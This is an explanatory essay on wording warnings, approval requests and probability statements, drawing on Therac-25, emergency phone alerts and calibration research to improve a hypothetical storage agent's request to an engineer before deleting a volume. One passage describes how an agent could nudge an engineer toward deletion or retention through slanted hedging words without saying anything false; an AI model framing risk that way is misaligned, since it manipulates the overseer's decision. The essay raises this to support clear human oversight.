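On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to the code for an electron beam. A software fault left the machine set up incorrectly. When she started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "MALFUNCTION 54" and "TREATMENT PAUSE". The only explanation she had was a sheet on the machine that described malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

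So even someone who decoded the message would not have learned which of two opposite problems had occurred. The screen also showed that the patient had received much less than the planned dose. Operators were used to frequent malfunctions that did no harm, and after a pause they could resume treatment by pressing "P" for "proceed". The operator pressed it, and the machine fired again. The patient had probably received about 100 times the intended dose, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the first overdose, another patient at the clinic received a fatal overdose, and the screen again showed "MALFUNCTION 54".

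A message such as "Dose unknown. Do not resume. Check the patient" would have been accurate and given the Therac-25 operator a reason not to press "P". Better wording alone would not have made the machine safe, because its own dose reading was wrong. The manufacturer later agreed to replace the cryptic messages and to make operators re-enter the whole treatment after any dose malfunction.

### Wording an AI agent's request

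The storage agent's message, "Potential issue detected. Continue?", has most of these faults. "Potential issue", like "MALFUNCTION 54", doesn't identify the problem, and "continue", like "adjust", can refer to opposite actions.

The other button is no clearer if it reads "Cancel". It could mean that the agent should keep the volume, that it should abandon the whole cleanup, or that the engineer wants to close the message and decide later. The prompt "Cancel the deletion?" above the buttons "OK" and "Cancel" is worse, because an engineer who clicks "Cancel" to stop the deletion may allow it instead.

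The evidence from cockpits and cars suggests some rules for these requests, though approval prompts would need their own tests. Each request should cover one action. The verb should give the direction of the change, and the request itself should state any target value rather than leave it on another screen. For example, "Extend backup retention from 30 to 90 days" is clearer than "Adjust the backup retention period", which could mean keeping backups for more or less time. The request should also name the object, because "this volume" is ambiguous if the engineer has more than one window open.

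If the volume is called billing-archive, the request could read:

> Permanently delete the volume billing-archive? It may hold the only copy of the customers' backups. The agent will continue cleaning up other volumes either way.

The buttons would be "Delete billing-archive" and "Keep billing-archive", so an engineer who reads only the buttons can still tell what each one does. "Continue" is unambiguous in the last sentence because its object follows it.

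"Keep" is slightly ambiguous, much as "level off" is. The engineer may want to keep the volume for good, or only until someone has checked it. The agent can allow for both by asking again before any later attempt to delete the volume.

This wording suits a request for approval. The other three kinds of message that the agent might send need different words:

| Kind of message | Wording | Reply |
|---|---|---|
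| Question | "Is there another copy of billing-archive? If you answer yes, the agent will delete this one." | "Yes, delete this one", "No, keep this one" or "I don't know, keep this one" |
| Report of a problem | "The agent kept billing-archive because it found no other copy. You do not need to reply." | None |
| Request to take over | "Take over the storage cleanup. The agent has stopped and will not restart by itself." | "Take over the cleanup" |

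The question includes what will happen after a "yes" because the engineer may otherwise take it as a request for information and not realize that the answer will permit a deletion.

An agent should give a command only when it knows which action is safe. TCAS can tell a pilot to level off because it has calculated that doing so will increase the distance between the aircraft. The storage agent does not know whether the volume is needed, so it has to ask. But if the company's system is due to erase the volume at 6 p.m., postponing the erasure is safe whether or not another copy exists, so the agent could send the command "Postpone the erasure of billing-archive, due at 6 p.m. today." If the company has already authorized the agent to postpone erasures, the agent should do so itself and report that it has.

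## What a complete message contains and how long it should be

Someone whose phone displays only "Leave now" knows what to do, but not who sent the message, what the danger is or whether it applies to their street. Mileti and Sorensen concluded in 1990 that a public warning needs five parts, and US guidance for phone alerts still follows their list. Each part answers a question that readers would otherwise look elsewhere to answer.

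| Part | Example | Question if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Mill County Sheriff" | Who says so? |
| Hazard and consequence | "Flash flood expected. The water may sweep cars away." | What is happening, and what could it do to me? |
| Location | "Homes between Mill Creek and the railway" | Does this mean me? |
| Time | "The water may arrive by 7 p.m." | How long do I have? |
| Protective action | "Walk uphill now. Do not drive." | What should I do? |

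Most American alerts have lacked an answer to at least one of these questions. Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, found all five parts in only 8.5% of the phone alerts they examined from the federal system's first ten years. The source and the time were the parts most often missing. Olson's presentation of the study gives the total as 6,080 alerts, excluding those from the National Weather Service and those about missing people.

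### What happens when a part is missing

In *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Bean, Liu and colleagues showed 468 people a warning about an imaginary radiation emergency. Some saw all five parts, and the rest saw a version with one part removed. The table gives the share of each group that scored in the upper half of all participants.

| Version | Knew what to do | Understood the risk | Felt at personal risk | Would look for more information first |
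|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No protective action | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |

Leaving out the protective action did the most harm, reducing people's knowledge of what to do (standardized effect −0.48). People who saw that version understood the risk about as well as the others, but few knew how to respond, and more of them wanted to look for more information before acting. When the message left out the hazard, fewer people understood the risk or felt threatened by it.

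People scored slightly higher without the source or the time, which suggests that a message can omit them, but the gains may be chance because each version had only about 78 readers. The participants had also volunteered for a study, so they had little reason to wonder whether the message was a scam. The ranking may not hold for other dangers either. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed each part in turn from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release, and the effects differed between the two.

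### The Austin police alerts

Outside a laboratory, people do wonder whether an alert is a scam. In May 2026, nearly 52,000 residents of South Austin, Texas, received an alert telling them to shelter in place because a "dangerous violent person with warrants" was nearby. According to KEDT's *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts*, the alert did not identify the police as its sender or name the city or a neighborhood. One reader assumed it was fake because it didn't mention Austin, and others thought its link looked like spam. The link led to a longer message, so leaving out the sender also meant that some people the police expected to click did not.

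Days later, more than 1,300 people in North Austin received an order to "evacuate immediately". About an hour afterwards, they learned that a "shelter in place" order, the opposite instruction, had ended. One resident who was about to leave work asked, "Does this mean I can't come home?" Others phoned the city to ask what was happening.

The alerts went out through a regional opt-in service, so even people who had signed up did not recognize them. The police have since promised to identify themselves consistently and to write more templates.

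A sender's name helps only if readers recognize it and think the sender would know about the danger. In the focus groups that Bean and colleagues held in Denver, most people trusted "Denver PD" more than "US DHS" (the Department of Homeland Security) in short messages, but one participant asked what the police knew about radiation. Another said that "US DHS" looked like something printed on packaged meat. Because small words were left out, some people read "Denver PD Shelter now" as directions to a shelter run by the police.

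### The tsunami alert that reached too many people

The old US tsunami alert had the opposite fault to Austin's. It was too definite about who was at risk. It read "You are in danger. Move to high ground or inland now." After a 2023 earthquake near Sand Point, Alaska, it appeared on phones across huge areas of the state, including many in places no wave could reach. A new version took effect on 24 March 2026, according to KMXT's *Updated tsunami warning alert is clearer, could reduce over-alerting in Alaska*.

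The new alert names the National Weather Service and says that dangerous waves and currents will probably flood "low-lying coastal areas". It tells people to move to high ground or inland, and to stay away until local officials say they can return. Someone who lives on a hill can now tell that the alert does not require them to move.

The new wording takes longer to read than the old, and a person on the shore has to judge whether they are in a low-lying area. The old wording was correct for people near the earthquake. Dave Snider of the Weather Service told KMXT that the underlying problem is technical, because the system cannot yet send an alert only to places at risk from a tsunami. Until it can, people have to work out from the wording whether the alert applies to them.

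Readers can't always tell whether a warning is meant for them. After a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in 2013, 29% of surveyed residents who had received a federal phone alert said it probably wasn't meant for them. Bean and colleagues suggest that "in this area", the usual phrase in such alerts, is too vague. In one of their experiments, adding a map that marked the reader's own position raised the share of readers who scored high on perceived personal risk from 48% to 64%. A map without that mark lowered it to 43%.

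### Short and long alerts

US phone alerts had a limit of 90 characters until 2019, when it rose to 360. Before the change, Bean and colleagues tested the effect of length by giving each of 155 people one of four versions of the radiation warning. As before, the shares are of people who scored in the upper half.

| Version | Understood and believed it | Felt at personal risk | Would look for more information first |
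|---|---|---|---|
| 90 characters, standard order | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| 90 characters, new order | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message, at 1,380 characters, did better than the standard one, with a standardized effect of 0.42 on understanding and belief. But the 140-character version was no better than the reordered short one, so a few extra words made little difference. The researchers thought that people mainly needed enough detail about what to do, and saw nothing special about 1,380 characters. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) also found that longer messages made people less inclined to search for confirmation, but this is not independent support, since the same six researchers wrote both works.

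No participant in the experiment read a 360-character alert, the format phones now use, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit fits into that length. Olson and colleagues found that 360-character alerts were more likely than 90-character ones to contain all five parts, which is indirect evidence for the longer format. Sutton (2025) told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that many agencies still send 90-character alerts.

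Extra length seems to help most when the danger is unfamiliar. In separate experiments with short and long messages, 28% of people who read a 90-character radiation alert scored in the upper half for understanding, compared with 51% for a tsunami alert of the same length. With 1,380 characters, the figures were 62% for radiation and 74% for a tsunami. People already have some idea of what to do about a tsunami, but radiation takes more explaining.

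The order of the parts had a weaker effect. In the longest messages, putting the instructions before the hazard annoyed readers, who had to read a list of steps before learning what had happened. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) recommends that a 360-character alert give the source first, then the hazard, location, protective action and time.

### Standard statements for 48 hazards

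Officials often have to write alerts in the middle of an emergency. The Lexicon gives them ready-made statements for 48 hazards, from blizzards to bridge collapses. Its developers split 470 message templates from eight American metropolitan areas into statements, merged those that meant the same thing, and had 15 specialists check the results. The final set has 112 instructions and 93 descriptions of how hazards affect people and places. Few of the templates described these effects, so the developers drew on official websites for them.

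The Lexicon gives specific instructions, such as to charge phones and backup batteries, where an ordinary alert might tell people to prepare for power cuts. The reviewers also deleted "stay away from sick people", partly because nobody in a public place can reliably tell who is sick.

Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested these statements in the experiment with 973 New Yorkers described earlier. They compared an incomplete alert of the kind that agencies usually send, a complete alert of the usual kind, and a complete alert built from the Lexicon. The Lexicon alert scored highest on understanding and belief. It is less clear whether this alert made people feel more able to protect themselves than the other complete alert did. The paper reports that it did better than both other alerts on this measure, but a project poster, Sutton, Olson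 and Cain's *The Message Design Dashboard*, reports only that both complete alerts did better than the incomplete one.

Sutton describes a repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities, where the Lexicon messages again did better. That presentation ranks the versions but doesn't give the size of the differences, so the advantage could be small. In the New York experiment, the choice of version also did not affect how much people wanted to search for more information, whereas the 1,380-character message did.

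The alerts in the comparison differed in several ways. For a police incident, the incomplete alert told people to stay inside and lock their doors. The usual complete alert said that a street was closed and asked people to avoid the area. The Lexicon alert also told people to avoid the area, but it put "AVOID" in capitals, mentioned possible traffic delays and gave a web address. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result, so the study supports using the Lexicon as a package more than any one feature of it.

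A message that contains all five parts can still fail because of one technical term. In places that use the terms, an "evacuation warning" means prepare to leave, and an "evacuation order" means leave now. Sutton told Congress that a significant portion of people in one study could not match the terms to these actions. Neighboring areas may use "Level 2" or "Set" to mean roughly the same as "evacuation warning". "Get ready to leave" and "Leave now" avoid the problem and are just as short.

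### What people say and what they do

All these experiments measured what people said about a message. *The Warning Lexicon* warns that when nothing is at stake, people tend to overestimate how readily they would protect themselves. An imaginary emergency also lacks the cues and demands of a real one, such as smoke, neighbors packing their cars or a child to collect from school.

Bean and colleagues' Boulder flood survey comes a little closer to measuring real behavior. Interviewers phoned 496 people who had received a federal alert and asked when they started to avoid flooded areas. Those who remembered getting a message with a link started an average of 112 minutes after the first alert, compared with 298 minutes for those who had received no link. People who had received more information about when the flood would arrive also acted sooner. More information about protective actions was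 associated with better understanding, but not reliably with faster action.

So the time seemed dispensable in the experiment but may matter more in a real flood. The evidence is weak, though. People were recalling times from about nine months earlier, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 10 hours in both groups. Those who received a link may also have been following the flood more closely. And the data are self-reported, unlike the radar recordings of pilots, which show actual behavior.

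### Do trained operators need all five parts?

Operators get messages all day about familiar equipment, whereas the public gets few alerts, usually about events it doesn't know well. The cockpit command "climb" contains only the action because pilots learned in training where the command comes from, what the danger is, whom it concerns and how fast to respond.

Even trained people sometimes need detail. One of the Denver focus groups was made up of emergency managers, and they said that the short radiation messages would make them look for more information before taking shelter. One manager would have acted immediately on an alert about a flash flood or an active shooter, but would have checked a radiation alert first because it was less familiar. The managers still preferred 140 characters to 1,380 because, in their view, the public doesn't read, though they accepted that only the longer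 message told people enough. This was one small group judging messages written for the public, so it is only a hint about how operators behave.

A reasonable rule is to leave out a part of the message only if every likely reader would know that information without looking it up. An engineer who runs only one agent doesn't need its name in every message, but the name is necessary if the engineer supervises 200 agents or if the message may be forwarded to a colleague.

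Length is a smaller problem for engineers than for pilots. At about 240 words a minute, a 60-word message takes 15 seconds to read, which is little compared with the six minutes the engineer might spend investigating. Moving the details behind a link saves some of that time, but the engineer may never open it. UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform* describes an experiment in which most readers of short summaries of scientific studies did not look further when they had the chance. Those who relied on the summaries alone knew less and drew more wrong conclusions. An engineer has a stronger reason to click than someone reading about sleep research, but a fact that could change the decision should still be in the message.

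### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". It describes the hazard vaguely and omits both the consequences and how users can protect themselves. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific warnings work better for people who ask chatbots about their health.

In this preregistered experiment, 500 American adults read five scripted conversations between a user and a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual one at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer. Some sets covered the risks of AI in general and others covered health risks. Half the sets also explained why the systems make such errors.

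The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation more than general ones. Explaining the causes had no clear effect. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be chance.

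The written comments suggest why. Many people concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Similarly, people who read the radiation warning with no protective action understood the danger but not what to do about it. People who already knew more about AI did gain confidence from the cards, perhaps because they could work out the missing action themselves.

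Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence, not whether people accepted bad advice, so the experiment does not show that the cards made anyone safer. Lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is wrong. The comparison also favored the cards. Each card stayed on screen for at least five seconds and people were asked to rate its importance, while the usual line needed no response and was easy to ignore. Some of the difference may come from making people stop and read, not from the cards' specific content.

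This is a reason for agents not to add "AI can make mistakes" to every request. The engineer could act on a more specific warning, such as "this agent did not check the archive account for copies."

### Completing the storage agent's message

The storage agent's original message was "Potential issue detected. Continue?" It has a hazard of sorts and an unclear action, but no source, location or time. A complete version could read:

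> Storage cleanup agent (production account): The volume billing-archive is on the deletion list, but it may hold the only copy of the customers' backups. Deleting it cannot be undone. Should the agent delete billing-archive? If you are unsure, keeping it is safer. The agent will not delete it without your approval and is continuing with the other volumes.

This message is about as long as the new tsunami alert and takes about 14 seconds to read. The source is the agent, and the "location" is the account and the volume, which the engineer can use to see whether the problem is theirs. The consequence is the permanent loss of the backups. The timing information differs from that in a flood warning, because the engineer needs to know that nothing will happen while they think. If the volume were set to be erased automatically at 6 p.m., the message would end with that deadline instead.

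The protective action is harder to write because the agent doesn't know whether the volume is needed. Public officials face a similar problem when a danger is still unclear. *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* (2023) found that messages with safety instructions worked better than bare notifications, and that messages emphasizing the reader's own choice made people more confident of choosing safely. The agent's message does both by leaving the decision to the engineer and naming the safer option in case the engineer is unsure.

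Software outside the agent should fill in the sender and the account. Otherwise a faulty agent, or an attacker imitating one, could put any name at the top. The source and the hazard should come first, because a phone's lock screen may cut the message off after a line or two. An engineer who sees only "Storage cleanup agent (production account): The volume billing-archive" at least knows which system needs attention, whereas "Potential issue detected" could have come from any system.

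## Saying how sure the system is

Two engineers read in the storage agent's message that the volume billing-archive "may" hold the only copy of the customers' backups. One could take this to mean a 1% chance, and the other a 50% chance. "May", "possible" and "likely" are verbal probabilities, words people use instead of numbers. Readers mostly agree on how to rank these words but disagree widely about the probability each one stands for.

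### What readers take the words to mean

In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) combined studies in which members of the public assigned percentages to words describing health risks.

| Word | Average | 95% confidence interval | Lowest and highest study average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 8–12% | 7–21% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 15–21% | 13–27% |
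| Possible | 43% | 37–50% | 37–62% |
| Probable | 70% | 67–73% | 66–74% |
| Likely | 72% | 70–74% | 66–94% |
| Very likely | 84% | 79–89% | 75–93% |

Individuals differ far more than these averages suggest. Some people take "rare" to mean a probability as high as 80%, and others take "very likely" to mean one as low as 20%.

"Possible" has the widest confidence interval in the table, and only "common" and "very common" had wider ones in the full review. This is probably because the word has two everyday meanings. Literally, it means any probability above zero, so a one-in-a-million accident is possible. In conversation, people often use it for something that has a realistic chance of happening. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes a synthesis of 20 earlier studies in which the answers for "possible" split into two groups, one near 0% and one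 near 50%. The average was about 37%, but almost nobody may have given an answer close to that. If a quarter of readers answered 0% and the rest answered 50%, the average would be roughly the same.

Other hedges can be just as vague. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) cites research in which people translated "not certain" as anything from 5% to 70%.

According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person seems to use words like "likely" fairly consistently, although some studies dispute this. Consistency makes disagreement between people harder to notice. If one engineer always reads "likely" as at least 50% and a colleague always reads it as at least 75%, neither has much reason to suspect the difference.

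### How the event changes the word

The same word can also stand for different probabilities depending on what it describes. People take it to mean a higher probability when the event is common, so a "good chance" of rain suggests a higher probability in Bergen than in Cairo. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on this base-rate effect and on a similar effect of severity. When two conditions were equally common, people thought "possible" deafness was more likely than "possible" insomnia, perhaps because they assumed the speaker was softening bad news.

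The severity effect is less dependable than the base-rate effect. In the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues combined, it was small and reversed. People estimated the probability of a "rare" severe event at 10% and a "rare" mild one at 14%. Those studies did not hold the base rate constant, so people may have given lower estimates for severe side effects because such effects are less common than mild ones.

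For the storage agent, the two effects could conflict. An engineer might read "possible" as a high probability because losing the customers' only backups would be severe, or as a low one because it hardly ever happens.

### Why "unlikely" is not just a low number

Words for probability also direct attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. Psychologists call this directionality. People asked to finish the sentence "It is possible that she will win, because..." give reasons for a win, such as her skill. If the sentence begins "It is uncertain that she will win", they give reasons for a loss. "Unlikely" also makes people think about why the event won't happen.

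Wording can change a decision even when the probability stays the same. Teigen describes an experiment in which people advised a patient about a new migraine treatment. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among those who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

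An AI agent could steer an engineer in the same way without writing anything false. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another copy of the backups exists. The agent could encourage the engineer to delete the volume by writing "there is some possibility of another copy", or to keep it by writing "it is quite uncertain that there is another copy".

"Unlikely" can also mislead people after the event. If it stands for 20%, the event should still happen one time in five. Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out in *When unlikely outcomes occur* that when it does happen, people may decide the forecast was wrong. An engineer who loses a volume after an "unlikely" warning might stop trusting an agent that had estimated the risk correctly.

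### Putting a number beside the word

Organizations often try to standardize what these words mean with an official scale. The US intelligence agencies use one called ICD 203, on which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. The scale helps only if readers see it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) compared ways of presenting the scale in a study of 924 members of the public, mostly Australians.

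Participants read eight sentences from intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the full scale, and a third could see the term's probability range by holding the mouse over it. The fourth group saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

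The researchers then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a range of 1–15% for "very unlikely" shares 10 percentage points with the official range. The two ranges together cover 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
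| Range appears under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over helped little, partly because about half of the people who had them never used them. Those who opened the scale did so for only two of eight sentences on average. Even among these people, the overlap rose only to 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over. A company that publishes a glossary of what its agents mean by "likely" should therefore expect most engineers not to open it.

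The test design partly explains the brackets' success, since people could repeat the range printed in front of them. Even so, the overlap was only 66%. With the numbers in view, people still tended to read "likely" as higher than the scale intended and "unlikely" as lower. They also disagreed more about "unlikely", where the standard deviation of their best estimates across the four groups was 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely".

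Wintle and colleagues always put the word before the number, but research using a different kind of question indicates that the order may matter. Suppose participants see a chart of past eruptions in which the longest lava flow was 25 km, and have to complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the lava will reach ... km". Many choose a distance beyond anything on the chart, such as 30 km, as if "unlikely" meant that the event never happens. *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) reports that "unlikely (20%)" also produced these extreme answers, but that people gave them less often when the number came first, as in "20% (unlikely)". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) also discusses this order effect.

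The task may exaggerate the problem, because someone who picks 30 km as an example of an unlikely distance might still understand an "unlikely" forecast to mean 20%. But putting the number first takes no extra effort, and nobody seems to have found a disadvantage.

### The case for words

Teigen makes the best case for keeping words even though numbers are clearer. Words are quick and familiar, and they suit events whose probability nobody can calculate. A doctor can honestly say that a patient "probably" has the flu, whereas "a 70% chance" suggests a measurement that the doctor never made. Ulmer and colleagues worry about this false precision particularly when the number comes from a machine. Some readers also find percentages difficult. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people who were better with numbers kept closer to the official scale.

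Using a round number or a range eases much of the worry that numbers look too precise. "About 20%" and "10–30%" are both clearly rough, and both are more informative than "possible". Barnes, who ran a Canadian intelligence unit's trial of numerical probabilities between 2004 and 2011, reported that analysts resisted them at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but later got used to them.

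People tend to prefer words when they say how likely something is, but numbers when they are told. In 10 of the 12 groups of patients and other members of the public that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, most people wanted a number, either alone or with a word. The engineer receives the agent's message, so the agent should suit the engineer's preference.

Words convey probabilities least accurately when the probability is very low. European rules for medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that occur in 0.01% to 0.1% of patients, but the public takes the word to mean about 10%, which is at least 100 times too high. This is a serious problem for AI agents because their most important warnings can concern small probabilities. In the earlier example of lost backups, the agent should ask about any risk above 1 in 5,000, but no everyday word distinguishes 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 100.

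A word may also reduce the benefit of the number next to it. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of information about side effects, found that people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was described in words than in numbers. The one trial that gave people both suggested that the word partly cancelled the benefit of the number. An agent that has a good estimate therefore needs to give the number, but can leave out the word.

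### What AI models mean by "possible"

Language models learned words for probability from human writing, and Petridis and colleagues tested whether they use those words with the same meanings as people. They showed 11 expressions to 19 models, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed with people on the numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

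The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also gave higher numbers than people did for "unlikely" and "improbable". A reader will therefore tend to infer less risk from these words than the model estimated. If an agent's estimate of the chance of data loss is 25% and it writes "unlikely", an engineer who interprets the word as the average person does will assume 18%.

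The researchers also checked whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number and asked for a matching word, then separately asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the smaller models did worse.

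This is a reason for AI systems to pass numbers to each other unchanged. If one agent turns 10% into "unlikely" and a coordinating program turns "unlikely" back into a number for its summary, the engineer may see 20%.

These results are limited because the human figures come from decades-old studies and each question presented the word without context. A model may also define "unlikely" one way when asked and use it another way when writing a warning.

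In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models use the words in practice by having them answer exam-style questions and express their doubt in words, then recording which answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, gives each word the value that best predicts whether answers containing it are correct. If a model is right in 60 of the 100 answers it marks "probably", the value for "probably" should be near 0.6. The method also pulls the values of similar phrases closer together, because a model may use some of them only a few times.

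For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" corresponded to 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. "Likely" corresponded to exactly 0, compared with 0.655 for people.

The published values for GPT-4o's phrases run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and all are multiples of 1/31. They look more like a ranking stretched to fill the scale than a set of success rates, so the value of 0.355 for "very likely" does not show that GPT-4o was right 35.5% of the time when it used the phrase. The ranking is still worrying, because "very likely" came well below "I think" (0.710), which sounds less sure. GPT-4o is an old model, so the values matter less than the method.

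A company could use the same approach on its own agents by counting how often each phrase turned out to be justified. It would need many cases. In one of Duan and colleagues' tests, predictions of whether an answer was right were barely better than chance with 100 examples and only somewhat better with 500. The company would also have to restart the count whenever it changed the model.

### Misjudging and misreading

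An engineer can end up with the wrong probability because the agent misjudged the risk, because the engineer misread the agent's word, or both. Suppose an agent estimates a 30% chance that each of 100 volumes holds the only copy of something, and describes this as "unlikely". The engineer takes "unlikely" to mean 18%, but 45 of the volumes actually hold an only copy. The engineer's estimate is 27 percentage points too low, with 15 points due to the agent's misjudgment and 12 to the misreading. Writing "30%" would remove the misreading but leave the misjudgment.

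A system is calibrated if events that it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Models have often been overconfident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) prompted models to state their confidence and found that, on average, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Training may be part of the cause, since the study also found that the people whose ratings shape these models disliked text that expressed uncertainty.

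More recent results are mixed. On the medical questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in calibration but third in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. So a company can't assume that its most accurate model is also the best calibrated.

An agent's risk estimates have to be calibrated, but they also have to separate risky cases from safe ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 volumes hold the only copy of something. An agent that reports a 5% risk for every volume is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the engineer decide which ones to check. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the models tested, but its stated confidence had almost no relation to which answers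 were right.

A model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer was generally better calibrated than its stated confidence, though for GPT-4o the difference was small. This works well for multiple-choice questions but is harder to apply to a storage agent that is unsure whether a backup exists somewhere it hasn't checked.

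### Whether hedging changes what people do

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's confidence from its writing. In the experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The model's internal probability was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

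In a second set of experiments, the answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and included either no explanation, a short one or a long one. People sensibly trusted the "I am not sure" answers least. But they also trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, and trusted those with no explanation least, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

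A sentence that gives the engineer a fact to check is useful, but writers who add a paragraph of the agent's reasoning to make the message complete may only make a doubtful claim more persuasive.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose opening words matched the model's internal confidence, by selecting the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the study used a system that matched its wording to its confidence every time.

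Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, which they answered after seeing the model's answer. Most of them didn't know enough to improve on the model's answer, even when they learned it was doubtful. An engineer who reads "20% risk" has the same problem unless the message also explains how to check the risk.

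Hedging improved people's answers when they could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." on half of the answers agreed with the system less often, and answered more questions correctly, than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance.

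This result alone doesn't justify making every agent write "I'm not sure". One kind of hedge had a statistically significant effect and the other did not, but that does not prove that the two kinds differ. Teigen mentions a related finding that people trusted a human manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". The researchers also placed the hedges at random, so people could not use them to judge whether a particular answer was right. The hedges helped because they made people more skeptical of a system that was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same skepticism could make people reject good answers.

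Hedges don't always reduce reliance, either. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the model expressed certainty. Their participants did a different task from Kim and colleagues' participants, so both results may be right. It is safest for a company to test its own hedges on its own staff.

### Replacing "possible loss of backups"

If the storage agent's warning reads "possible loss of backups", the engineer can't tell how likely the loss is, why the agent suspects it or how to find out. A better version has a number, a well-chosen word, the reason for the doubt and a check that would settle it:

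> There is about a 20% risk that billing-archive holds the only copy of the customers' backups. The agent found no other copy in the production account, but it cannot search the archive account. Searching the archive account for "billing" would settle this and take about two minutes.

A 20% chance would usually be called "unlikely", but that word would direct the engineer's attention to the backups being safe. "Risk" keeps attention on the loss, and the number keeps "risk" from sounding more alarming than it should.

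The 20% should come from records if possible. For example, the agent may have handled 50 similar volumes, 10 of which turned out to have no other copy. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the message should say "about 20%", because "20.0%" would overstate the precision. Without such records, the agent could get a percentage from its language model, but an engineer would probably give that guess more weight than it deserves. It would be better to write "The agent cannot estimate the risk" and keep the reason and the check.

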